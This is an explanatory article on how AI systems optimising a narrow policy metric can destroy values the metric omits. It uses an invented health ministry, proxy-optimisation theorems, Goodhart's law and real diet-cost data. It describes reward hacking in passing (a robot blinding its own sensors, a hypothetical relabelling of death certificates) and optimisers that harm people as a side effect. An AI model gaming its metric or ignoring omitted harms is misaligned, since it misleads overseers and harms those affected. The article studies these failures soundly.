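# Unintended large-scale consequences of AI recommendations that ignore costs outside the optimised metric

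## What does it mean for an AI recommendation to ignore costs outside its metric?

An AI system can help people choose a policy by scoring the possible plans and recommending the one that scores best. The score has to be based on something measurable, such as deaths, waiting times or tax revenue, but the people who will live under the plan usually care about many other things too. So the best-scoring plan can destroy things they value that the score leaves out. This can happen even if the system works as its designers intended and forecasts every consequence correctly. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, treat the problem as a fault in the objective that people give a machine. Economists study a closely related problem, which they call externalities.

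### A health ministry and four plans

Suppose a health ministry in a country of 10 million people and 4 million households asks an AI system for the plan that most reduces deaths from cardiovascular disease (disease of the heart and blood vessels), diabetes and cancer. The system can choose from four packages. The country and all the numbers in the table are invented.

| Package | Measures | Deaths averted a year | Jobs lost | Households that must give up customary food |
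|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Salt limits, tobacco tax | 4,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| B | Package A plus sugar and alcohol taxes | 6,000 | 10,000 | 15% |
| C | Public canteens serving a fixed diet, with displaced food workers as staff | 8,800 | 20,000 | 95% |
| D | Bans on meat, sugar, alcohol and tobacco | 9,000 | 400,000 | 90% |

The ministry asked only about deaths, so only the deaths column matters to the ranking, and the answer is D. It is the correct answer to the question. But D averts just 200 more deaths a year than C, and it costs 380,000 more jobs, which is 1,900 jobs for each additional death averted. The step from A to B costs 4 jobs per death averted. Ranked by deaths alone, both steps are simply improvements. (The 400,000 jobs lost under D amount to one for every 25 inhabitants, children and pensioners included.)

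Nobody in the ministry decided that saving a life was worth losing 1,900 jobs, though some people may think it is. The system would have recommended D even if it meant losing ten times as many jobs for each life saved.

C is not obviously the best plan either. Going from B to C averts 2,800 more deaths with 10,000 more jobs lost, or about 3.6 jobs per death averted, which looks better than the step from A to B. But it also raises the number of households that must give up their customary food from 600,000 to 3.8 million. A ministry that added only job losses to its request could easily end up with a plan that has the country eating in canteens.

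*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) describes the AI Economist, a framework that uses simulation to search for policies that optimise any quantifiable objective, and applies it to public health and the economy in the United States. When the simulated states put more weight on health, their health index rose on average and their economic index fell. When the federal government put more weight on health, both state indices tended to rise, because federal subsidies softened the trade-off. But the federal economic index fell because of the cost of borrowing, which an analyst who looked only at the states' figures would have missed.

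*What are some scenarios where an aligned AGI actually helps*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, collects imagined cases similar to the ministry's, in which a very capable AI does something beneficial that people hate. In one, it bans meat to reduce animal suffering and global warming; in another, it removes alcohol and coffee to end the harms of addiction. The ministry's system doesn't need the power to impose a plan, as these AIs do, because it only answers a question.

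### Metric, objective and what lies outside them

The *metric* is the measured quantity that people tell a system to improve, here yearly deaths from the three diseases. The *proxy objective* is the objective they actually give the system in place of everything they want, here to make the metric as low as possible. The *true objective* is everything that the people concerned value, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Culture in the Code* (2026) notes in a footnote that AI systems optimise proxies for goals, which are themselves imperfect representations of values. In this case, fewer deaths from three diseases stands in for a healthier population, which stands in for people living well, and something people value can be lost at either step.

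Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise the gap in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by *L* *attributes*, which are features that people value, such as health, income or food custom. The true objective depends on all *L* attributes, while the proxy objective depends on only *J* of them. In the ministry's table, *L* is at least three and *J* is one. An *omitted cost* is a loss in an attribute that the proxy leaves out.

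Designers leave costs out of a metric partly because nobody can list everything that people care about, and partly because some attributes are much easier to measure than others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks content for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so they build their metric from revenue and engagement quality. A health ministry is in much the same position, because it has death certificates but probably no record of the dishes that families cook at festivals. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) separates the bad practices behind such outcomes into ignorance, error and the pursuit of short-term goals. The distinction matters because a ministry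 that never thought of the butchers needs information, while one that thought of them and went ahead needs a different remedy.

A gap between the two objectives need not do damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint mostly about far larger disasters, gives a simple example. If the proxy score is always the true score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, the numbers differ but the ranking of plans stays the same. Under the preprint's definition, a criterion is defective when at least one of the plans that score highest on it is unacceptable by the standards people actually hold. Without C and D on the ministry's list, the metric would put B first, and plenty of governments could defend B. The metric would still omit jobs and food custom, but the omission would do little harm, because the serious damage comes from the more drastic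 options.

A *side effect* is a change that an action causes besides the one people chose it for. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies undesirable side effects by several properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the system could have avoided them while still doing its task. Most of Package D's job losses are avoidable, since Package C achieves nearly the same reduction in deaths with a twentieth as many. The loss of customary food is harder to avoid, because these plans save lives by changing what people eat, and both packages that avert more than 6,000 deaths affect at least nine-tenths of households.

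In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. Nokhiz and colleagues apply the term to optimisation, where it means an effect on third parties that the objective function (the formula the system maximises or minimises) does not reflect. A butcher who loses his shop under D bears an externality. If the ministry forgot to count its own cost of running the canteens in C, that cost would also be omitted, but it would not be an externality because it would fall on the body that made the decision. Side effects and externalities can also be welcome. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that people really want to avoid negative externalities, and that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

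Whether the ministry's system counts as faulty depends on whose goals we judge it by. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. If the ministry cares only about the three diseases, D is a success of direct alignment but a failure of social alignment. If the ministers also wanted people to keep their jobs but failed to say so, direct alignment has failed too. The second reading seems likelier for a public body, which is supposed to care about citizens' welfare, but real ministries have narrow remits, so the first isn't far-fetched.

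### The 2016 statement of the problem

Amodei and colleagues explain the failure with a robot that has to move a box across a room, where a vase of water stands in the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and listing every possible kind of damage may not be feasible.

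"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that an objective about only one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the others. A system that optimises it might then cause "major disruptions of the broader environment" for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

Both halves of the claim are easy to check against the table. If the jobs lost under D changed from 400,000 to zero, or to a million, D would still come first, which is what indifference means here. If D averted 8,801 deaths a year instead of 9,000, just one more than C, it would still come first, and 380,000 more jobs would be lost than under C to avert that one extra death a year.

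Amodei and colleagues suggest that designers really want something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints". They also argue that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may reflect what people prefer. This is persuasive for a vase in an office but less so for public policy, because the present state of the invented country includes the deaths that the ministry is trying to prevent, and some of the country's customs help to cause them. The farms and kitchens may well reflect people's preferences, but not every change to them is a loss.

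Two years earlier, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made a stronger claim in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, replies that extreme values are not immediately obvious. They are likely when the system maximises or minimises a quantity, but might not be when the quantity only has to reach some plausible value. The ministry's wording matters for the same reason. If it had asked for at least 5,000 fewer deaths, B, C and D would all have met the request, which gives no reason to prefer B to the other two. Only D meets a request for the largest reduction, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under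 certain conditions, this kind of maximisation reduces the omitted attributes as far as possible.

### Reward hacking, error and malice

Three other failures can produce a bad plan from a health ministry's computer, and they call for different remedies.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for finding no mess, so it switches off its own vision. The ministry's equivalent would be a plan to have doctors write "old age" instead of "heart disease" on death certificates, which would improve the metric without extending anyone's life. Under D, however, deaths from heart disease really do fall, and an auditor who checked the certificates against the bodies would find nothing wrong. Better measurement of deaths, the natural defence against reward hacking, would therefore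 not help the butchers.

Factual error is the most familiar of the three. The system might forecast 9,000 averted deaths where the true figure is 3,000, or assume that people will obey a ban on alcohol when many would brew their own. Such errors are a serious danger in food policy. *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions* (2024), which examines language models as predictors of policy outcomes, notes that results are sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. An omitted cost differs from a factual error because it would remain a problem even if the system knew everything. Amodei and colleagues say that a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Here the system has the whole table and every entry is correct, yet D still ranks first.

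From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a system lacks information about a cost or has an objective that excludes it. Saisubramanian and colleagues count some gaps in knowledge among the causes of negative side effects, and mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing on the street. The cars' objective of avoiding obstacles was good, but they lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds, which their makers later added. A system that lacked the information that meat bans close slaughterhouses would have the same kind of gap. Adding that information would make its forecast more complete, but would not change its recommendation as long as jobs stayed out of the objective.

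The system can recommend D without malice, since neither it nor the ministry has to want the harm. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* compares such systems to the fairy-tale genie, who is literal but bears no ill will. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse separately for a similar reason, because in misuse a person supplies the harmful aim and the system may follow it faithfully. A minister who asked for a plan to ruin the meat trade would be misusing the system, whereas the ministry in the example meant well.

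Fixing all three of these failures would therefore not fix the original one. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) reaches a related conclusion through a thought experiment about a government that uses AI to optimise its taxes for social and economic equality. The tensions it identifies arise in a system that works as intended. It argues that transparency rules and sound engineering can only partly address them, because a fair and transparent system still fits the ideal of finding the most efficient means to a given end.

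### From recommendation to law

A box-moving robot breaks the vase itself, whereas the ministry's system produces a document that can lead to slaughterhouse closures only if somebody adopts it. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that systems that only output a recommendation to human users "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", but that a machine controlling an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

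Their example of a recommending system was speech software, and the judgement is sound for that case because a person can notice a bad output and easily refuse it. Some systems called recommenders hardly have such a person. Korinek and Balwit describe a social network whose operator runs a recommendation model to maximise user engagement, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. The model achieved its assigned goal, and no individual user could avoid the polarisation by ignoring suggested posts.

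A government can refuse an AI's advice, and may well do so, but if it accepts, the loss can be much larger than when a family follows advice, and it falls on other people. A family advised to give up meat would consider how much it likes meat and the trouble of learning to cook without it, so the people deciding would also bear the loss. A ministry that adopts D decides for 4 million households, and the law binds those that would have refused. Even a small chance of adoption therefore matters. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the ministry adopts D when it would otherwise have adopted C, the expected loss is 3,800 jobs, against an expected gain of 2 averted deaths a year.

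Sienicki and Sienicki describe a division of labour in which people set the objectives and permissions, models generate recommendations or actions, and institutions determine how those outputs take effect. A system without direct access to the outside world can still do harm through people who act on its output. Some designs allow for this by leaving room for people to judge the output first. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes an automated search through measures against three harms of generative AI in the media, including unemployment. The search is meant to find promising directions, which policymakers would then evaluate with their existing methods.

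How much such an evaluation can catch depends partly on what the system reports. If the ministry receives only the line "Package D, 9,000 deaths averted", its officials may never learn that Package C exists or that averting each of the last 200 deaths would eliminate 1,900 jobs. If they receive the full table, they can see what they would be giving up, even though the system and its metric are the same.

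## Why does stronger optimisation make the omitted costs worse?

The ministry's metric becomes dangerous only when the list of plans extends beyond Package B. A more capable system can search more plans and identify the highest-scoring one more reliably, and both improvements make the ministry more likely to receive Package D.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents an optimiser's strength by a number *k*. One of its examples is the Boltzmann optimiser. If all options start out equally likely, this optimiser chooses each one with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of *k* times the option's score. The table below applies this rule to the four packages, with deaths averted (in thousands) as the score.

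| *k* | Chance of choosing D | Expected deaths averted a year | Expected jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6,950 | 108,000 |
| 1 | 53% | 8,815 | 222,000 |
| 10 | 88% | 8,976 | 355,000 |

At *k* = 0, the system chooses without regard to the metric. Raising *k* from 0 to 1 eliminates about 61 extra jobs for each extra death averted, and raising it from 1 to 10 eliminates about 820. Stronger optimisation therefore improves the metric, but more jobs are lost for each further death averted.

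The table comes out this way because the invented list happens to have a very damaging plan at the top. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is the best-known attempt to explain why the top of a real list would be damaging too.

### Attributes, a proxy and a limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world, *s*, by giving each of its *L* attributes a score, where higher is better. The true objective *U* rises whenever any score rises, and the proxy objective *Ũ* rises with the score of each of the *J* attributes it includes. The rest are the "unmentioned" attributes. Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible score, *b*ᵢ.

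A limit on which states are possible, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, creates the conflict. The function *C* increases with every attribute, so each improvement uses up part of a finite capacity. Once that capacity runs out, raising one attribute means lowering another.

The optimiser then moves the world from its starting state through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route it takes.

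Their Theorem 1 shows that if the process settles at a state *s*\*, every unmentioned attribute *k* has fallen to its minimum (*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ).

Suppose the process settled with health as its only goal and income still above the minimum. Reducing income by a tiny amount, ε, would free capacity to raise health by some amount, δ. This new state is possible and scores higher on the proxy, so the original state was not the best. The argument holds however small δ is compared with ε, so the process would keep trading income for health no matter how many jobs were lost.

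Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and note that its end state may not be bad. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where it isn't. In the example, two attributes, *x* and *y*, can add up to at most 5, people value the state at *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Maximising *y* drives *x* to its minimum, as the theorem requires, and this is what people want, because each unit of *y* is worth two units of *x* and displaces only one. The omitted costs become a problem only if this trade-off gets worse as optimisation continues.

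### A worked example

Stronger optimisation usually does make the omitted costs worse, and a simple numerical example shows how. Suppose the ministry's country has four attributes: health, income, food custom and free choice. Each has a score of 0 or more, *U* is the sum of the scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same sum and limit for their website example. The country starts with health at 3 and the other three at 5, a total of 18. The system raises only health, and whenever it has to lower the other scores, it lowers them equally.

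| Health | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 8.3 | 3.2 | 18 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Health can rise by two points, to 5, without lowering the other scores, because the squares initially add up to only 84, which is below the limit. The total is then 20, the highest possible. Any further gain in health lowers the other scores. Going from 5 to 6 lowers them by 1.1 points in all, and going from 8 to 9 lowers them by 2.8. The final tenth of a point, from 9.9 to 10, lowers them by 2.4. When health reaches about 8.3, the total is back to where it started, with better health and less of everything else. Beyond that, the country would have been better off leaving the system switched off.

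Anyone watching the health score alone would see steady progress the whole way.

Equal cuts reduce the total least. At a health score of 8, they leave a total of 18.4, but the system could just as well keep income at 5, cut free choice to 0 and lower food custom to 3.3, for a total of 16.3. However the cuts are divided, a health score of 10 uses the entire capacity and leaves nothing for the other three.

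Adding a second attribute to the proxy helps, but not enough. If the system maximises health plus income, it ends with both at about 7.1 and the other two attributes at zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes in their version, and each eventually produced a loss. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues observed similar curves in 2023 in a more realistic setting, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with a simplified model of the reward.

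Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a measure of when an exchange is worth making, which they call *sensitivity*. For attribute *i* it is

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

which is the true value of a little more of the attribute divided by the capacity that it uses up. They gloss it as how much people care about the attribute in the current state. In the worked example it equals 1 ÷ (2*s*ᵢ), so an attribute matters more the scarcer it is.

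At the start, the sensitivity of health is 0.17 and that of the other three is 0.10, so moving capacity to health raises the total. When health reaches 5, all four sensitivities are equal and no exchange can raise the total. When health reaches 9, its sensitivity is 0.06 and that of the others is 0.20. A unit of capacity would do more than three times as much good in any of the other three, but the proxy contains only health, so the system keeps moving capacity to health and the total falls.

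### When is the loss certain?

Theorem 2 gives a condition for this kind of reversal in general. Take any level of true value *u*, and collect all the states that are possible and that people value at *u* or more:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}.

The condition is that this set is *compact* for every *u*. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Neth's example with *x* + 2*y* fails this condition because one can keep giving up *x* for *y* forever without reaching such a state.

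If the sets are compact, then for any *u*, however low, and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, each omitted attribute has a threshold *B*. If the attribute's minimum is below *B*, complete optimisation of the proxy leaves people at *u* or worse. Under the same theorem, if the sets aren't compact, someone can construct an incomplete proxy that avoids this outcome.

Falling sensitivity usually makes the sets compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the sets are compact when three conditions hold. First, the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero. Second, *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms for each attribute. Third, a further unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of capacity. Most policy goods plausibly meet the first condition. For example, the tenth hospital in a town adds less than the first.

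Whether maximising health leaves the country worse off overall depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Suppose no plan available to the ministry could push income, food custom or free choice below 4. Maximising health would then drive all three to 4, as Theorem 1 requires, and health would stop at 7.2. The total would be 19.2, which is better than the 18 the country started with. If the minimum were 3 instead, health would reach 8.5, but the total would be 17.5, which is worse than at the start.

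Neth's first objection to the compactness condition is that it is too weak to explain the failure. In his example, the attributes are happiness and beauty, the possible states are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither score below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimisation always ends at a combined score of about 4.25, wherever it begins. A society that starts at 3 and 3 therefore loses, while one that starts at 2 and 2 gains slightly, even though the set of possible states is compact in both cases.

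He also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every true objective with a lowest possible value. He argues that optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and he proposes two other conditions instead.

Both objections seem right, and they change what one should conclude from the theorem. "Arbitrarily bad" applies to attributes that can fall without limit, but a country can't lose more jobs than it has. In practice, a ministry needs to know how far its omitted attributes are above their minimums today. Food custom is far above its minimum, since C takes it from 95% of households in one step. Neth adds that the theorem describes only the long run and doesn't specify how fast the attributes fall. A government that adopts one plan every ten years may never get near the end state.

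### Deaths cannot fall below zero

The ministry's metric has a ceiling, because no plan can avert more deaths than would otherwise have occurred. The model assumes that the proxy can always increase, so at first sight it does not apply to this metric.

A ceiling on the proxy doesn't by itself stop an optimiser from sacrificing more income. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow any proxy that keeps rising with its attributes, and such a proxy can rise forever without passing a ceiling, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never passes 1. If each further sacrifice of income averts a few more deaths but never all of them, the exchange argument behind Theorem 1 works at every step, even though the gains get smaller and the sacrifices don't.

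If the metric can reach its best value with capacity left over, further harm to the other scores stops improving it, but the metric still doesn't penalise that harm. Suppose a health score of 8 means no deaths from the three diseases. The system can then stop with the other scores at 3.5 and a total of 18.4, because taking more from them would not improve the metric. But it has no reason to prefer this state to one with health at 8 and everything else at zero, since the metric would be the same in both.

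For the three diseases, the ceiling is probably too far away to matter. Someone who avoids a heart attack at 60 may well die of cancer at 85, and a real ministry would run out of tolerable measures long before it eliminated these deaths. A country with no inhabitants would also score perfectly on the metric, though nobody wants that outcome. The claim of unlimited loss therefore doesn't apply to the ministry. Lowering the death count would still sacrifice things the metric omits, however, and over the range a government would consider, each further reduction would sacrifice more than the last.

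### Objectives that leave nothing out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study proxies that omit some attributes. Neth calls these *subset proxies* and notes that there are other kinds. A proxy might include every attribute but combine them too simply, for instance by adding up scores that people don't value equally. It might also measure something that people don't care about in itself but that tends to go along with what they do care about. Neth treats the model's restriction to subset proxies as a limitation, not a refutation, and thinks they are worth studying because measurement is so often difficult.

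Cross and colleagues show that, despite this limitation, a ministry can't escape the theorem just by listing everything its citizens value. They consider *tradeoff proxies*, which contain every attribute and always rise with each of them, but may trade one attribute for another at different rates from the ones people would accept.

The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If the possible states are bounded, then for any state on the frontier there is a tradeoff proxy whose optimum is exactly that state. The worst outcome of optimising such a proxy is therefore as bad as the worst state on the frontier.

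In the worked example, the outcome is health at 10 and everything else at zero. The objective counts income, food custom and free choice, and its score rises with more of each, yet optimising it leaves none of them. The total can't fall below 10, because optimising a tradeoff proxy never reduces one thing without increasing another. Cross and colleagues find that such a proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has an odd shape, which they describe as not terribly natural.

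Giving an attribute the wrong weight is a milder error than omitting it. A *weight* sets how much of one attribute the system will trade for a unit of another, and in the worked example all four attributes should have the same weight. If the system gives health twice its proper weight, it settles at 7.6 for health and 3.8 for each of the others, a total of 18.9, so the country still gains on its starting 18. If it gives health three times its proper weight, the total is 17.3 and the country loses. The country breaks even when health has a little over two and a half times its proper weight. Including every attribute therefore allows for some error in the weights, but not an unlimited amount.

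Testing the system's objective before relying on it may not protect the ministry. Cross and colleagues examine tests that compare the system's valuation of each state with people's own. Suppose officials checked all four packages and accepted a system that agreed with the public on at least three. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the public regards no package as perfect, this test can accept a system that gives its highest score to the package people like least. They illustrate this with a railway junction that has four switch settings, where the controller values three correctly but gives the highest score to the one that makes two trains collide. The problem is worse with continuous states and valuations, where any test that tolerates some disagreement, however small, will accept some catastrophic proxy.

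These proofs show that bad objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues say they have not shown them to be likely. In the continuous case, the objective matches people's preferences almost everywhere but has a thin spike of very high value at the worst state, and they concede that this is not a natural thing for training to produce. Estimating how likely such an objective is would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce, which their model does not specify.

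### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about people's wishes a designer would have to put into a fixed objective before a highly capable system could safely maximise it. They consider only *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. The ministry's request is one such objective.

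Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A system that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes will mostly achieve nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. They call the best such a system can do the *contemporary value*. A system that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective does far worse, because it is competent enough to rearrange everything for a goal nobody wanted. The best result for this second kind of system is the *primordial value*, which they expect to be near zero. They set a safety threshold between the two values and count anything below it as a catastrophe.

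Their first theorem is a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must hold:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + *σ̄*/2).

Here *V*† is the safety threshold, *V̄* is the primordial value and *σ̄* is its standard deviation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The number *p* is the highest chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. If *p* is tiny, most of the safe outcomes the designer describes will be unreachable, so the objective needs a long list of alternatives.

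The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a second term of 0.01 and a *p* of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In their example of an agent that writes and maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list of alternatives might include millions or billions of outcomes. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare among all outcomes.

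The first theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so if the ministry discovers that people hate a ban on beef, it has learned nothing about how they would take a ban on pork. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes are equally reachable. This argument is less convincing for broad groups. A capable government could nearly always find some way to reach an outcome in which most people keep their jobs, and if *p* is close to one for a group like that, the multiplier nearly disappears.

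Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They let the system favour policies that score well on the proxy but penalise it for straying from the best uninformed behaviour. A number *λ* sets the strength of the pull towards the proxy. Given any information about people's wishes, however little, some proxy and some value of *λ* let the system do better than the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some uninformed policies have a chance of turning out better than others.

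The four-attribute country also has a Goldilocks range. People gain if the system stops at a health score between 3 and 8.3, and they gain most at 5. But the ministry can't tell from the theorem or the health score that 5 is the best place to stop.

### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

Economists call the general pattern *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once it becomes a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John et al., 2024) finds the same pattern in settings as different as central government and biological evolution, and describes it as a pressure that pushes an imperfect proxy away from its goal.

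Goodhart's law doesn't specify whether pursuing a measure merely makes it useless or does active damage. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the second case the strong Goodhart regime, in which the true objective falls as the proxy rises, possibly without bound. They think this is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the milder outcomes require narrow conditions that real objectives are unlikely to meet. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how far developers optimise it.

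A plan's score can be written as its true value plus an error. When a system picks the highest-scoring plan from a vast number, the winner's score will be extreme. How much of that score is true value and how much is error depends partly on the *tail* of the errors, meaning how often very large errors occur.

If true values and errors both follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the top-scoring plan's lead over the average plan is real, so searching harder keeps finding better plans. This changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³. An error above 10 then occurs once in a thousand plans, while a true value ten standard deviations above the average occurs less than once in 10²³. A plan that scores above 10 therefore almost certainly scores that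 high because of its error.

If the metric's errors are unrelated to the plans' true values, a plan that wins because of a large error is about as good as one picked at random. The search wastes effort but does no harm. It does harm only if the large errors come from damaging plans. This happens when a metric omits costs, because the more uncounted damage a plan does, the more the metric overrates it.

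Cross and colleagues credit Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) with finding conditions under which a catastrophic form of Goodhart's law is likely when developers train language models on people's ratings. According to the paper's title, a Kullback–Leibler penalty does not mitigate the problem of heavy-tailed errors. This result is compatible with Goldilocks' law, although Marklund and colleagues use the same kind of penalty. Goldilocks' law assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, which rules out an infinite tail, and it states only that some proxy and some degree of restraint will work.

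The ministry is less exposed to heavy-tailed errors than the maker of a language model might be. Its score is the number of deaths averted, which can't exceed the number of deaths, so a forecasting error can inflate it only by a limited amount. But this limit doesn't affect the exchange argument of Theorem 1, which doesn't involve errors.

### What do the proofs assume about the optimiser?

All of these theorems describe a machine that actually maximises its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the optimiser to eventually raise the proxy to its highest attainable level, or without bound if there is no such level. Cross and colleagues let *k* go to infinity. In Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, the system knows the true environment and selects the best policy for its objective. Neth says it is controversial whether one can model AI systems as maximisers in this way.

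Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model always departs somewhat from its objective, even if the developer specified that objective perfectly, because training searches a limited class of models on limited data and stops before it finds the best one. They argue that this departure adds to the harm rather than reducing it, since it is a second gap between what people want and what the system does, on top of the gap in the objective itself.

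The main theorems also assume that people write the objective once and then leave the machine to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that loss is no longer guaranteed if the machine holds the unmentioned attributes fixed, or if people revise the objective as the work goes on. Marklund and colleagues likewise expect better results from a system that keeps learning what people want than from one with an objective fixed in advance.

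How well the theorems apply to the ministry depends on the kind of system it has bought. A program that forecasts deaths for every plan on a list and prints the lowest figure is built to optimise, and is limited mainly by the length of the list. A language model that an official asks for a plan is harder to classify. Marklund and colleagues note that AI systems deployed after training, with their parameters frozen, are not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective, though some researchers worry that they may behave as if they were. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when such systems are safe.

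## What have health-first plans cost in income and custom?

Governments were adopting plans that did large, uncounted harm long before AI systems could supply them, and economists have since measured some of that harm. Diet is the closest real counterpart to the invented ministry's problem, because experts have worked out what a whole population should eat to avoid heart disease, diabetes and cancer.

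### The price of the reference diet

In 2019 the EAT–Lancet Commission, an international group of scientists convened by the organisation EAT and the medical journal *The Lancet*, published a reference diet meant to protect health and the environment. A second edition followed in October 2025. EAT's *Analysis outlines pathway to health, equity, and a liveable planet* (2025) says a worldwide change of diet could prevent up to 15 million premature deaths a year. The 2019 estimate was 11.6 million, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *This dietary pattern could save lives and the planet*. The gain would come from less chronic disease, and Medindia's *Fixing food systems to save health and planet* lists the same three diseases as the ministry's metric. These figures assume that people everywhere change their diet, so a real policy would probably prevent fewer deaths.

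The diet is much milder than Package D. *Affordability of the EAT–Lancet reference diet* (Hirvonen, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2019 version, which supplies about 2,500 kilocalories a day, including a glass of milk, some poultry and fish, 31 grams of sweeteners, and 14 grams of beef, lamb and pork (about 100 grams of red meat a week).

The 2019 commission did not estimate what the diet would cost, so Hirvonen and colleagues did, using 2011 retail prices for 744 foods in 159 countries. In each country they chose the cheapest item in each food group, added up the cost of the required amounts, and compared the total with household income per person, which they had for 141 countries. The median cost was $2.84 a day, in dollars adjusted for differences in price levels between countries.

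The diet typically cost about 6% of average household income in high-income countries and about 89% in low-income countries. Someone living on $3 a day who bought it at the median price would have 16 cents left for rent, fuel, clothes and medicine. For at least 1.58 billion people, nearly a quarter of the population of the countries studied, the diet cost more than their entire income. The number who could not afford it was certainly higher, since people have to pay for things besides food. However, national average prices don't reflect differences between town and country, and some households grow part of their own food.

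Fruit and vegetables were the most expensive part of the diet, at 31% of the cost. Meat, eggs and fish made up 15% and dairy 13%. For people in rich countries the diet mostly means eating less meat, but very poor people would have to buy more meat, fish, eggs and milk than they do now. The diet cost 60% more, on average, than the cheapest foods that would supply an adult with 20 essential nutrients.

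A diet that people can't afford makes them poorer only if a government enforces it, for example by taxing or banning the cheap foods that poor households live on. If the diet remains advice, people can keep eating what they ate before, but then their deaths from heart disease don't fall as the plan promised.

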